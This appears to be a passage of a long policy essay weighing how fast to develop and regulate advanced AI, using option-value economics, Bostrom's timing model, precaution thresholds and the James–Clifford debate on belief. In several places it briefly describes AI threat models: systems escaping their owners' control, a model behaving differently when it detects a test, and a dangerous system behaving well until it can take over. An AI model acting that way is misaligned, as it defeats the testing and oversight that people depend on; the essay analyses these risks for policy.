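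The argument requires AI that can compete with people in almost every role, but not a sudden jump in ability. Such AI would be close to strong AGI, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect soon. The early stages might even be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated everything. A government that judged its policy by wages would therefore see nothing wrong until late in the process.

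### Whether societies would notice in time

In both of these accounts, trouble in one part of society makes trouble elsewhere worse, and little counteracts it. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the accounts are implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

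People have resisted impersonal systems before. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale and can't care whom they hurt. People have lived with both for centuries, and have used labour laws, pensions and courts of appeal to reduce the harm somewhat.

But people can notice a harm and still fail to correct it. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI while studios still needed people to write scripts. A strike has little force once the employer can do without the strikers, so workers would have to act before AI can replace them, when the danger still looks remote. Replacing workers doesn't weaken their votes in the same way, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth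 to influence both policy and public opinion.

The harm also has to become visible before it becomes too hard to reverse. Wages and growth may not reveal it, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its share of the economy. A society that watched these figures would be better off than the self-torturer, who can't tell from his dial when to stop. Differences between countries would help too, because people in one could see what had happened in another. But a country would still need some way to hold back without losing out to countries that didn't.

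*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintended and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come downstream, from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with most of that.

Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing another bloc who have lost theirs, and he thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over what people *expect* AI to do. He doesn't claim that resistance would make AI safe. His objection is a good reason to doubt that humanity would gradually lose power without resisting, but a weaker reason to expect that people would correct the right mistakes.

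### How few people make the largest decisions

Decisions about *using* AI are spread across more than a billion people and many businesses. Any of them can stop using it, and most of their mistakes affect few other people.

Decisions about what AI to build are concentrated in a few companies. Jedlička writes that the seven largest US technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. When the White House wanted safety commitments, it needed only six companies. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

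Control can be narrower still within a company. In October 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, an article in Fortune, described the company's plan for selling shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public investors who disliked the company's direction could therefore do almost nothing about it. Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to train a model, though, so the seven founders don't necessarily approve each one.

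Kahn used his railway example to point out that a business makes one large decision by adding up the small choices it expects from its customers. A person who pays for a chatbot to write emails helps pay for the next, more capable model, but nobody asks that person whether the company should build it. The company can say that it is giving customers what they want, and each side can see the other as responsible.

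Having few decision-makers makes it easier to consider the larger question. The leaders of six companies could meet in one room, which is impossible for a billion users. But an agreement among six American companies doesn't bind their Chinese competitors. A small group also has fewer of the watchdogs that Lindblom relied on. The auditors might become watchdogs, though the companies will hire them. The minimum standards for internal controls also aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due.

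Even a company with very concentrated control can drift into a large decision. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code as engineers accepted one change after another. The founders may have the power to decide whether AI should take over AI research, but they could find that their staff have already handed over most of it. An auditor who checks each decision separately could miss this, just as the self-torturer would. It would be more useful to publish running totals, such as the share of research that no person has reviewed, and to have the board set in advance the level at which work stops until the board votes.

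## What waiting is worth when some outcomes cannot be undone

A board that stops work until it votes loses time. The delay is worthwhile only if the directors might learn something that would change their vote and if they couldn't correct a mistake just as well afterwards. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about land.

### Developing a valley

In 1974, the economist Claude Henry and, separately, Arrow and Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* asked when to make an irreversible change. Mäler's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002) presents their argument as a choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it.

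Suppose, with invented figures, that developing a valley brings its owner 3 this decade and 5 in the next. Leaving it alone for both decades will turn out to be worth either 12 or 2, with equal chances. If she will never find out which, she develops it now, because developing brings 8 and preserving brings an average of 7. But suppose she will find out at the end of this decade. She can then keep preserving the valley if that is worth 12, or develop it late for 5 if preserving is worth only 2. Preserving it for now is therefore worth 8.5 on average, so she should wait.

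The prospect of learning raises the value of preserving the valley by 1.5. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value, and it is the kind of option value that matters here. It exists only when the uncertainty will clear up and the change can't be undone. If the owner could restore the valley for free, she would develop it at once and reverse the decision later if necessary. If she didn't expect to learn anything new, she would gain nothing by waiting.

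Mäler shows that uncertainty doesn't always mean people should go slowly. If the owner can restore the valley at some cost, the prospect of better information can justify developing less of it at first, or more, depending on the costs and benefits. Many decisions about AI are expensive but not impossible to reverse, so Arrow and Fisher's result doesn't settle them, and the costs and benefits have to be worked out for each case.

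### A worked case for one AI system

Suppose a company has built a new AI system. If the system is sound, deploying it brings society a gain of 10. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case deploying it does permanent damage of 100. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5.

The company could instead test the system for a year. The delay reduces the payoff by 1, and the tests have a 50% chance of revealing whether the system is flawed. If they do, the company deploys the system only if it is sound, which is worth 9.5 on average. If they don't, the company faces the same gamble as before, worth 4.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 − 1, or 6.

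Waiting prevents the loss L only if there is a flaw (probability p) and the tests done in the meantime find it (probability q), so it reduces the expected loss by q·p·L. Waiting is worthwhile when q·p·L is greater than c, the loss from waiting itself. Here q·p·L is 2.5 and c is 1, so waiting is worthwhile.

The gain of 10 doesn't appear in this condition, because the company collects it from a sound system either way. (This holds only if the company would deploy without further news. If the chance of a flaw were 20%, deploying now would be worth −12, and the real alternative to testing would be to abandon the system. Testing would then be worth 3.)

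The answer changes easily. The table alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 4.5 | 6 |
| The company can reverse the damage, which limits the loss to 5 | 9.25 | 8.4 |
| People can discover the flaw only by deploying the system | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| There is a 0.7 chance that a rival deploys the same system during the year | 4.5 | 4.25 |

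If the chance of a flaw is still 5% but the company can limit the loss to 5, testing saves only 0.125 on average and still costs 1.

If the flaw shows up only in use, q is zero while the company waits, so it loses value by delaying and learns nothing about the flaw. A trial might be better if harm grows with the number of users. Suppose the company runs the system at a tenth of its eventual use for a year, with the same 50% chance of discovering a flaw. If a tenth of the use does a tenth of the damage, the trial is worth about 5.9, compared with 4.5 for full deployment. But if even a small trial can do the full damage, as it might with a system capable of escaping its owner's control, the trial is worth only 3.6.

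The last row assumes that the rival's system would bring society the same benefits and the same danger. Waiting then saves 2.5 only if the rival also holds back. The chance of that is 30%, so waiting saves 0.75 on average. The first company should wait only if the chance of being overtaken is below 60%. If the two companies could agree to wait, the original case would apply again, with a value of 6. A company that counted only its own profit would have even more reason to hurry, because if its rival went first, it would lose the gain and suffer the damage anyway.

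People can therefore agree on how likely a flaw is and still give opposite advice. People who see AI as normal technology tend to think most damage can be repaired and that we will learn about it mainly from use. People who expect a momentous choice doubt both claims, but may still oppose waiting unless others in the race wait too.

### Rules that are hard to undo, and damage that lasts

Regulation can be costly to reverse too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) describes two irreversibilities that "work in opposite directions" and that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if the smoke proves harmless, which is a reason to delay regulation. But pollution may stay in a lake for decades, which is a reason to regulate before all the evidence is in.

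In Pindyck's example, a policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. By the ordinary calculation, the policy's benefits exceed its costs by $500 million, so the government should adopt it immediately. The government could instead wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm rises to $30.

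| Share of the pollution that disappears each year | Possible yearly harm per ton after ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | Wait, by $87 million |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | Act now, by $162 million |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | Wait, by $506 million |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | Wait, by $341 million |

Longer-lasting pollution can reverse the answer, as the second row shows. Greater uncertainty now favours waiting, even though the worst outcome is worse. Pindyck explains that waiting keeps the government from wasting $2 billion if the pollution proves fairly harmless, and the more harmless it might prove, the more the government could regret having acted early. If the pollution proves very harmful, the government still adopts the policy, but ten years late.

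The comparison with AI may fail at that last step. Pindyck's government can still stop the pollution after ten years, with limited extra harm in the meantime. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, bad news might arrive too late for any policy to help. Uncertainty then gives the government much less reason to delay regulation. The pollution example fits AI's effects on schools or jobs much better.

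The downsides of regulating AI would include abandoned projects, a lead lost to foreign rivals, and powers that officials are slow to give up. Pindyck also considers a policy that the government can partly reverse and whose cost it can partly recover. He points out that firms expecting a repeal will probably delay some investment until they know whether it is coming. An expiry date would limit the harm from a mistaken AI law, but companies might likewise do less to comply in the meantime.

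### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). They model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

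Nobody knows at the start whether the technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one lowers the probability that it will. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, beginning with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up once it is fairly sure the technology is safe.

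Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for the better technology partly because it would do more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay matters less.

Adoption over forty to sixty years would be close to the pace at which electricity changed factories, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about that slowly without intervention. Acemoglu and Lensman don't. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt AI too quickly, and often in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from using AI to spread disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy. Taxes designed for each industry could correct this, but a government would need to know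 a great deal to set them. A simpler policy is to let low-risk industries choose freely whether to adopt AI and bar the most dangerous uses until a fixed date.

The economist Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how much they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people discover harm only by using AI. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology. If half of them adopt a harmful technology, society has a 50% chance of discovering the harm.

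Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that a harmful technology does damage of 5 in each, and that people value the second period at 0.9 of the first. If μ is the probability of harm, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 5μ in the first period. If AI proves harmful, people stop using it. If it doesn't, they gain another 0.9. The expected total is positive when μ is below about 32%, compared with 20% if there were no chance to learn. (The general formula in Gans's draft would give 46% instead of 32%, because it has a minus sign where his derivation gives a plus.) A government that can stop using a technology if it proves harmful can therefore have good reason to adopt it, even when it expects the technology to do more harm than good at first.

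If a government can't reverse adoption, the best level of early adoption depends on how likely it thinks harm is. With the same figures and a 15% probability of harm, the best level in the first period falls from 100% to about 73%, because the share that adopts early can't go back. At 22%, a government that couldn't learn would adopt nothing, but one that can learn should adopt about 44% to find out whether the technology is harmful.

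| How people learn about harm | Effect on early adoption if they can reverse it | Effect on early adoption if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Speeds it up | Slows it down for optimists, can speed it up for pessimists |
| By testing, or as time passes | None | Slows it down for optimists, has no effect for pessimists |

The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about how people learn. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with many physical products, and badly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, an exam board can't find out in a laboratory what chatbots will do to students' motivation over ten years. The launch of Fable 5 supports him to some extent, since thousands of hours of testing did not prevent a damaging report from outside researchers within days.

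However, Gans's assumption that learning grows in step with adoption overstates the case for fast adoption. Releasing AI to a million users rather than a billion would probably still reveal most of the common problems. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles analyse this kind of limited testing in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with AI's risks in the best way for society. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends small experiments rather than a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them.

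Gans's paper is also mostly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. He treats extinction as a worry about artificial general intelligence, and his model doesn't cover it. In a separate paper, he argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That argument is much less convincing for a disaster that causes far more damage than the company could pay for, or that leaves no court to hear the case.

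### A short pause just before launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about superintelligence, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that people alive today should generally want it fairly soon. He thinks building it is better compared to risky heart surgery than to Russian roulette, the comparison others have used. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligent system might learn to cure.

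Bostrom begins with a simple calculation. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

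He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. People should launch when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk starts at 50% and research halves it each year, they should wait just under four years, until it is about 3%. If research instead cuts it by a tenth each year, they should wait more than nine years and launch at a risk of almost 19%. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because too many would die waiting for a small improvement.

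In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after a company has a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. If researchers can also test the system, the company should decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. It should launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

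Bostrom's tests are informative because he assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption, since they think a dangerous system may behave well until it is strong enough to take over. If they are right, q is close to zero during the pause, and a string of passes is little evidence that the system is safe.

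Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003 he had shown that if one counts everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the danger of extinction. The 97% limit no longer holds on that count, because a failed launch would also prevent future generations from existing. Even among people alive today, someone old or gravely ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old. Surgery differs from a launch in this respect, because a patient consents only for himself.

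### When nobody knows which kind of decision it is

These models take as given whether the harm can be undone, but disputes about AI are often about that very question. A government might have to decide on a precaution without knowing whether its choice is momentous or ordinary.

Let p now stand for the probability that the decision is momentous. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning precautions against a danger that was ordinary and correctable. M is the cost of neglecting a momentous decision, and e is the share of that cost that the precaution would prevent. Taking the precaution costs (1 − p)·F on average and saves p·e·M. It therefore pays when

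p > F / (F + e·M)

If F is 1 and M is 50, a precaution that always works (e = 1) is worth taking when p is above about 2%. One that prevents only a tenth of the loss (e = 0.1) is worth taking when p is above about 17%. So someone who gives the momentous-choice view a 10% chance should favour the effective precaution and oppose the weak one. Many people who think the normal technology view is probably right would still have reason to take some precautions. It is also unclear whether such probabilities mean anything.

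The figure of 50 is arbitrary, and it seems far too low if the loss is human extinction. With M at 10,000, even the weak precaution is worth taking when p is above 0.1%. The formula then seems to justify nearly anything proposed in the name of safety. This should make us suspicious of the other side of the calculation, where the only drawback of a precaution so far is a modest false alarm.

Precautions can do serious harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Research might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary halt might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive system to enforce it. If the pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later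 pause that would help.

Some of these harms raise F, the expected harm from a false alarm. If a precaution against an ordinary danger has a 10% chance of causing further harm of 40, F rises from 1 to 5, and the threshold for the weak precaution rises from 17% to 50%. Other harms reduce e. If a pause prevents 10% of the expected loss but adds 15% by pushing research into secret programmes, e is negative, and the pause makes things worse however likely the decision is to be momentous.

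A precaution can also leave people less prepared if it fails. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat a policy of restricting models.

The objection that a pause could backfire needs evidence as much as the worry that AI is dangerous does. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he mentions that a failed campaign might still attract money to safety research. Someone who demands proof that AI is dangerous before accepting a precaution can't reasonably reject the precaution because of unproven side effects.

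### Thirty days, or a ban

Two American policies are at opposite ends of the range. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

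The table puts illustrative figures for both into the formula, with M at 50 throughout. It also includes a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which Casar called a priority in November. The values of F and e are invented.

| Policy | False-alarm cost F | Effectiveness e | Worthwhile if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access that prevents 5% of the expected loss | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Early access that prevents 0.5% of it | 0.1 | 0.005 | 29% |
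| US ban on recursive self-improvement | 3 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Broad ban that other countries join | 20 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Broad ban in the US alone | 20 | 0.1 | 80% |

Early access involves only a short delay, so it doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. In the worked case, a year's delay meant a loss of 1, and the expected loss from a flaw was 5. A thirty-day delay would mean a loss of about 0.08, which would be justified if the examination had more than about a 1.6% chance of revealing whether there was a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing when the order was only a rumour, thought such evaluations could help by giving defenders more time to prepare.

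However, early access helps only if somebody acts on what the examiners find. Companies take part voluntarily and would have to be willing to delay a release. Early access also comes too late for any danger that begins when a company uses a model internally. If the momentous decision is to let AI take over AI research, a government that first sees the model 30 days before its public release may have missed that decision, and e for that danger is close to zero. Starting the examination when a company first uses a model internally would be little more burdensome and could achieve much more.

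A broad ban would also prevent internal use, at least in the United States. The country would lose much more, because it would give up or postpone most of what advanced AI could do for medicine and everything else. How much it would lose depends heavily on the list of precursor traits. If the list covers systems that people already use, as Reason's title asserts, F is high even if the normal technology view is right and there is no superintelligence to ban. A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would leave those systems available.

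Whether other countries join makes the largest difference in the table. A worldwide ban would also be the hardest to end. Bostrom worries that it might lead people to abandon advanced AI permanently, since no one would be doing the research that could show what they were missing. He sees fewer side effects when a leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead would last only a few months, which may be too short to learn much.

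By James's test, a ban that Congress can repeal is easier to reverse than the creation of a superintelligent system. This advantage is why Arrow and Fisher's argument seems to favour a ban. But the deaths that AI could have prevented during a long ban are irreversible too. A supporter of the ban has to believe that waiting will teach people how to build such systems safely, or that nobody should ever build them.

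Both policies, even the milder framework, have some of Narayanan and Kapoor's marks of an extraordinary intervention. The ban would restrict companies before any harm occurred, but Congress would have to debate and pass it. The framework came from an executive order, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding details in early November. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much the tests find, and e depends on that.

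### What both camps would do now

Governments can act before choosing a value of p. Regulators face a version of Collingridge's dilemma, and in *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend building the government's capacity to regulate now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about transformative AI. In the worked case, this capacity raises q, because a government with expert staff and good information learns more from any delay.

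The joint statement in Asterisk shows how much of this the two camps already support. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecasters behind *AI 2027* on these measures:

- Invest in alignment research, including ways to read a model's reasoning and internal workings, and to supervise systems that are more capable than their overseers.
- Treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and don't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. Other controls should work even if alignment fails.
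- Keep today's AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Their examples include nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should examine systems both during training and at the end of it.
- Protect whistleblowers, and give outside safety researchers legal protection for their work.
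- Build technical expertise in government, so that officials can follow AI's progress and help to coordinate defences.
- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, because rapid progress hidden from the public would be dangerous.

They also agree that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about AI's strengths and dangers by using it. So even the forecasters who fear a sudden loss of control accept part of Gans's case for learning by doing. But none of them recommends forcing AI into everything as fast as possible.

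Most of these measures cost little if AI proves to be normal, and several make other precautions work better. An auditor who sees a system during training can find a problem before the company starts to rely on it, and a whistleblower can report one that the company has decided to ignore. The limit on AI's control of critical systems may prove more expensive, because companies that obey it could lose business to those that don't. The agreement may also break down over this limit. The forecasters think that handing important decisions to AI might make sense once the systems have been rigorously shown to be aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will continue to control AI and decide how to use it.

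Agreement among experts hasn't produced much law. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, which would be a start, but the companies could withdraw that promise.

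## Whether to suspend judgment, and about what

A government can protect whistleblowers and require audits without deciding which view of AI is right. Officials and company leaders could still adopt whichever view seems more likely, or suspend judgment until they have better evidence. The choice has practical effects, because a company convinced that its system is safe will probably watch it less closely than one that is unsure.

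### James's argument, step by step

James thinks that when an option is living, forced and momentous and the intellect can't settle it, our "passional nature" (our hopes, fears and other feelings) *must* decide it. He argues that even leaving the question open is a choice based on feeling.

James first separates two aims that people easily confuse, believing what is true and avoiding error. Someone could avoid all error by believing nothing, but would then have no true beliefs. Believing everything would bring in every truth along with every error, as the Princeton course notes on James point out.

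James denies that evidence can tell us how much weight to give each aim. Clifford would rather believe nothing than risk believing a falsehood. James thinks this shows only a fear of being fooled, and compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

The last premise is that religious belief is a forced option, because if a religion is true, a person who suspends judgment about it misses its benefits as surely as someone who rejects it. Suspending judgment therefore risks missing a truth, just as believing risks accepting a falsehood. Since evidence can't show which risk is worse, James concludes that people may choose for themselves which one to take.

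He agrees with Clifford about most other cases. Where missing a truth isn't momentous, he thinks we should wait for evidence, and he says people seldom need to act so urgently that a false belief is better than none. His argument must also be limited to questions the intellect can't settle. *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* explains that this limit would be arbitrary if James were only listing the benefits of believing. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, you would benefit from believing it however strong the evidence against it, but you couldn't use James's argument to justify doing so.

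That limit excludes much of the AI dispute. Whether AI research will keep accelerating is a question of fact, and companies could help settle it by publishing how fast their research effort has grown. But James also asks whether people can always safely wait for evidence, so one could read him as including questions that evidence will settle too late.

Other questions in the dispute are about values, and more data won't settle them. Two legislators could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about how to weigh the patients whom faster AI progress might save against a risk to people not yet born. James says that moral questions can't wait for proof, because we can use science to learn what exists but not to compare what things are worth. His argument is most convincing for these questions.

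### Whether a forced choice forces belief

Even a very urgent decision about AI may not force anyone to believe anything. James gives "Either call my theory true or call it false" as an example of an avoidable option, because the listener can decline to judge. Likewise, the normal technology view is either true or false, but nobody has to decide which. Directors who must either release a model today or hold it back can also leave open whether it is safe.

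James thought religion was different, and compared the doubter to a man who won't propose to a woman until he is sure she will turn out to be an angel. The man loses her as certainly as if he had married someone else. But he could propose while still unsure. James ends the lecture with travellers caught in a snowstorm on a mountain pass, who will freeze if they stand still and may fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path. They have to choose a path, but they could follow the most promising one while thinking it only 30% likely to be right.

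James answers this in a footnote, arguing that because belief is measured by action, anyone who forbids us to believe in a religion also forbids us to act as if it were true. He says his whole defence of faith "hinges upon action", and that if faith made no difference to conduct, arguing about it would be a waste of time. This reply works only if people can't act on a possibility without believing it, but they do so whenever they buy insurance. For AI, James's argument therefore supports acting before there is proof, whether by launching a system or by restricting one, but it doesn't show that anyone may become convinced before then.

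James also claims only a right to believe "at our own risk", and an AI developer's mistakes put others at risk. The Princeton course notes on James point out that he never really considers a belief on which other people's welfare depends. Their example is the leader of a revolution who can win only by believing in victory, but whose followers will suffer terribly if the revolution fails. Clifford would forbid the belief, while James could be read as permitting it. The head of an AI laboratory who needs confidence to keep going is in a similar position, except that most of the people at risk never chose to follow.

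### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Sometimes a belief affects whether it comes true. James describes a few robbers who can loot a train full of brave passengers. The robbers can count on one another, but each passenger fears that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else joins in. If each passenger expected the others to resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

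The belief that an AI race is inevitable could work the same way, with a worse result. Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to pause. To use invented figures, a joint pause is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and pausing alone is worth nothing. Each laboratory should then pause if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to pause. If both put that chance at 70%, both pause, and if both put it at 20%, both race. Either way, each was right about what the other would probably do. The fact that companies are racing therefore doesn't show that a race was inevitable.

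Trust isn't enough if a laboratory could get 12 by racing while the other paused, because racing would then be better whatever it expected the other to do. A treaty that fined a laboratory 3 for racing would make trust matter again, but each laboratory would pause only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to pause. Anyone who says that the race is inevitable should therefore explain whether the incentives make it inevitable or only the laboratories' distrust of each other does.

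Even where trust is enough, the laboratories need only a high enough credence, which they can get by checking on each other. A private act of faith wouldn't help much, because the passengers on James's train act on what they expect each other to do. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, partly because its rivals hadn't stopped, it gave those rivals a reason to expect less restraint.

The kind of race also matters. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race to *adopt* AI carelessly, because accidents would mostly hurt the country that did so. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The AI Futures Project replies that an arms race is largely military, and that the US military depends on models from civilian companies. Both could be right, since a country might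 rush to develop the best models while its hospitals and banks adopted them slowly.

### Clifford's shipowner at an AI company

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes how the owner of an old ship came to feel certain that it was safe. He told himself that it had come home safely from many voyages and storms. He trusted Providence to protect the families on board, and he dismissed his suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. When the ship sank, he collected the insurance money. Clifford accepts that the man's belief was sincere, but says he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him".

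Suppose a chief executive's staff report that a new model behaves differently when it seems to detect a test. She remembers that people worried about every earlier model and that no disaster followed. She trusts her engineers and thinks the critics are unfair. By launch day she sincerely believes the system is safe. But the earlier models were less capable, so their record is weak evidence that this one is safe. Her company will also receive the revenue, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Clifford would judge her just as severely if the launch went well, because he objects to how she came by her belief.

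One could object that her mistake is launching the system, and that she may believe what she likes as long as she tests it first. Clifford agrees that she has to test it but doubts that she would do it properly, because a person who holds a strong belief, or even wants to hold one, can't investigate as fairly as someone who is really in doubt. That is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing. It is a weaker reason to condemn the belief, because a company can let its executives be confident if people who doubt them design the tests and can stop the launch.

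Clifford's rule applies to critics too. His other example is a society of campaigners who accuse prominent citizens of stealing children to teach them a religion. An official inquiry finds the accused innocent, using evidence the campaigners could easily have obtained. Clifford would blame the campaigners even if a later inquiry had proved them right. An activist who relies on a rumour to accuse a company of hiding a dangerous system makes the same mistake.

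People can still act before they have proof. Clifford says it is often our duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief, because acting may give us the evidence we need. The shipowner could have sent the ship along the coast with a willing crew and no emigrants. Anthropic also acted on a probability when it put strong safeguards on Mythos Preview. James and Clifford therefore disagree much less about what people may do than about what they may believe.

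### When high stakes are a reason to withhold belief

For James, high stakes count against withholding belief, because there is more to lose by missing a truth. The philosopher Mark Schroeder thinks high stakes can equally be a reason to withhold it. In *stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of ‘knows’*, a 2008 draft of a paper he published in 2012, Schroeder discusses an example by the philosopher Jason Stanley. Hannah sees long queues at her bank on a Friday and considers coming back on Saturday. She was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and it was open. If she can deposit her pay at any time, it seems fine for her to say she knows the bank will be open. If a bill is due and her account is nearly empty, the same memory no longer seems enough for her to say so.

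Schroeder explains the difference by comparing how bad it is to believe something false with how bad it is to fail to believe something true. The bill makes the first error worse but not the second, since Hannah can avoid all risk by joining the queue. He then changes the story so that it is twenty minutes to noon on Saturday, only one of the bank's two branches is open, and she has time to try just one. Now she will miss the payment if she picks the wrong branch or can't make up her mind. Because both errors have become worse together, he thinks her evidence is as good as it would be if no bill were due.

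His last relevant case is about two NASA engineers choosing an alloy for a space shuttle. Early research favours one alloy, but a mistake could kill astronauts and the engineers can wait for more research, so they should withhold judgment. James writes as if we were all in Hannah's position on Saturday morning, while people who want to delay advanced AI think its developers are more like the engineers.

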